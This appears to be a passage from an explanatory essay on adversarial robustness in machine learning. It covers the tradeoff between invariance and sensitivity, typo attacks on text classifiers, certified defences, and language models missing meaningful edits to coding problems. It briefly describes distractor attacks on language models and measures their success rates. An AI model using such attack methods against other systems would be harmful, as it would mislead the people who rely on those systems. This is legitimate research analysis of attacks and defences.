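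The arithmetic results are encouraging, but they apply only partly to the irrelevant sentences discussed earlier. In those arithmetic tests, the prompt identifies the text to ignore, so the model doesn't have to decide whether a neighbour's shampoo matters. A wrong answer other than the attacker's target also counts as a failed attack, so the attack success rate can be near zero even when accuracy is well below 100%. The evidence for typing errors is even weaker, because asking Claude Opus 4.5 for intermediate steps barely reduced its losses.

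### When ignoring a change is the mistake

All these defences aim to keep the answer the same after a small edit, which is wrong if the edit changes the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies this conflict with images of handwritten digits. The two kinds of failure it describes correspond to oversensitivity and overstability. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different digit. Some harmless changes, such as faint noise over the whole image, may be larger than ε*. A guarantee for changes up to ε* leaves out those harmless changes, but a guarantee that includes them also requires the model to give the same answer after some changes that turn one digit into another.

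Researchers tested a model that was proven to be at least 87% accurate when each pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images that they altered automatically within this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the labels that people gave the altered images only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on 50 images altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right. On the automatically altered images that people no longer gave the original label, an ordinary network with no defence agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five networks built to resist small changes.

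We can see whether text has the same conflict by looking at words one letter apart. Suppose an attacker may delete one inner letter from a word in the verdict "The best of the summer" or "The bust of the summer".

1. Deleting a letter turns "best" into "bst", and it turns "bust" into "bst" too.
2. A guarantee for the first verdict requires the label "positive" for "The bst of the summer".
3. A guarantee for the second requires the label "negative" for the same text.
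4. So no system can have both guarantees.

If typos can turn two sentences with different labels into the same text, any classifier must get one of them wrong. For example, "best" and "bust" can both become "bst". A rule against edits that form real words does not prevent this, because "bst" is not a word. A rule that protects first and last letters stops "not" and "now" from sharing a typo, but "best" and "bust" still can. In the version of Jones and colleagues' encoder that maximises stability, all words that share a typo have the same code, so BERT receives the same text whether a sentence says "best" or "bust". Jia and colleagues found the same problem when they considered merging every word with its neighbours. One group would have contained 19,122 of 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

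A more general version of the argument doesn't rely on special words. Anyone can turn one review into any other by changing one letter at a time. If no single edit could change the label, every text would have the same label. A guarantee must therefore fail for some texts, and at best it fails only for meaningless ones.

But the conflict comes from defining the set by counting letters. If the set contains only valid edits, a careful reader passes every test in it, so the two aims are compatible. Most readers would take "The bst of the summer" as praise, so it is a fair test if the original word was "best" but not if it was "bust". If the sentence continues "with empty seats in every row", it is a fair test only for "bust". The set therefore has to depend on context, which is hard to arrange. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always places texts or images with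 the same label closer together than those with different labels is as hard as the classification task. Anyone with such a measure could label a new example by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

CluCERT's definition of a certified answer allows an attacker to replace a word with any other word. Taken literally, a certificate for one changed word in a problem about 48 pencils means that the answer stays the same when 48 becomes 84, even though that answer would be wrong for the new problem.

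Training can aim at both failures. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) trains language classifiers on edits that should leave the label unchanged and on edits that should change it, and reports better resistance to both kinds. If so, a gain against one failure need not cause an equal loss against the other.

Large language models can also miss changes that matter. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 programming problems from the website LeetCode. When they swapped a crucial word, such as "max" for "min", 46% of the programs still passed the tests for the original problem. They count the other 54% as having adapted, although a program can also fail the old tests because it is wrong. The models' reasoning versions did not adapt more often.

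When Ismailov and Asanova deleted words step by step, about 85% of the programs still passed. They report that 90% of the prompt was gone by the end, but they also describe deleting a tenth of the remaining words ten times, which would leave about 35%. The models had probably seen these well-known problems in training and could recognise them from the function's name, since hiding the name lowered the pass rate. They may therefore have missed the changes because they had memorised solutions, rather than because they had learned to tolerate small edits.
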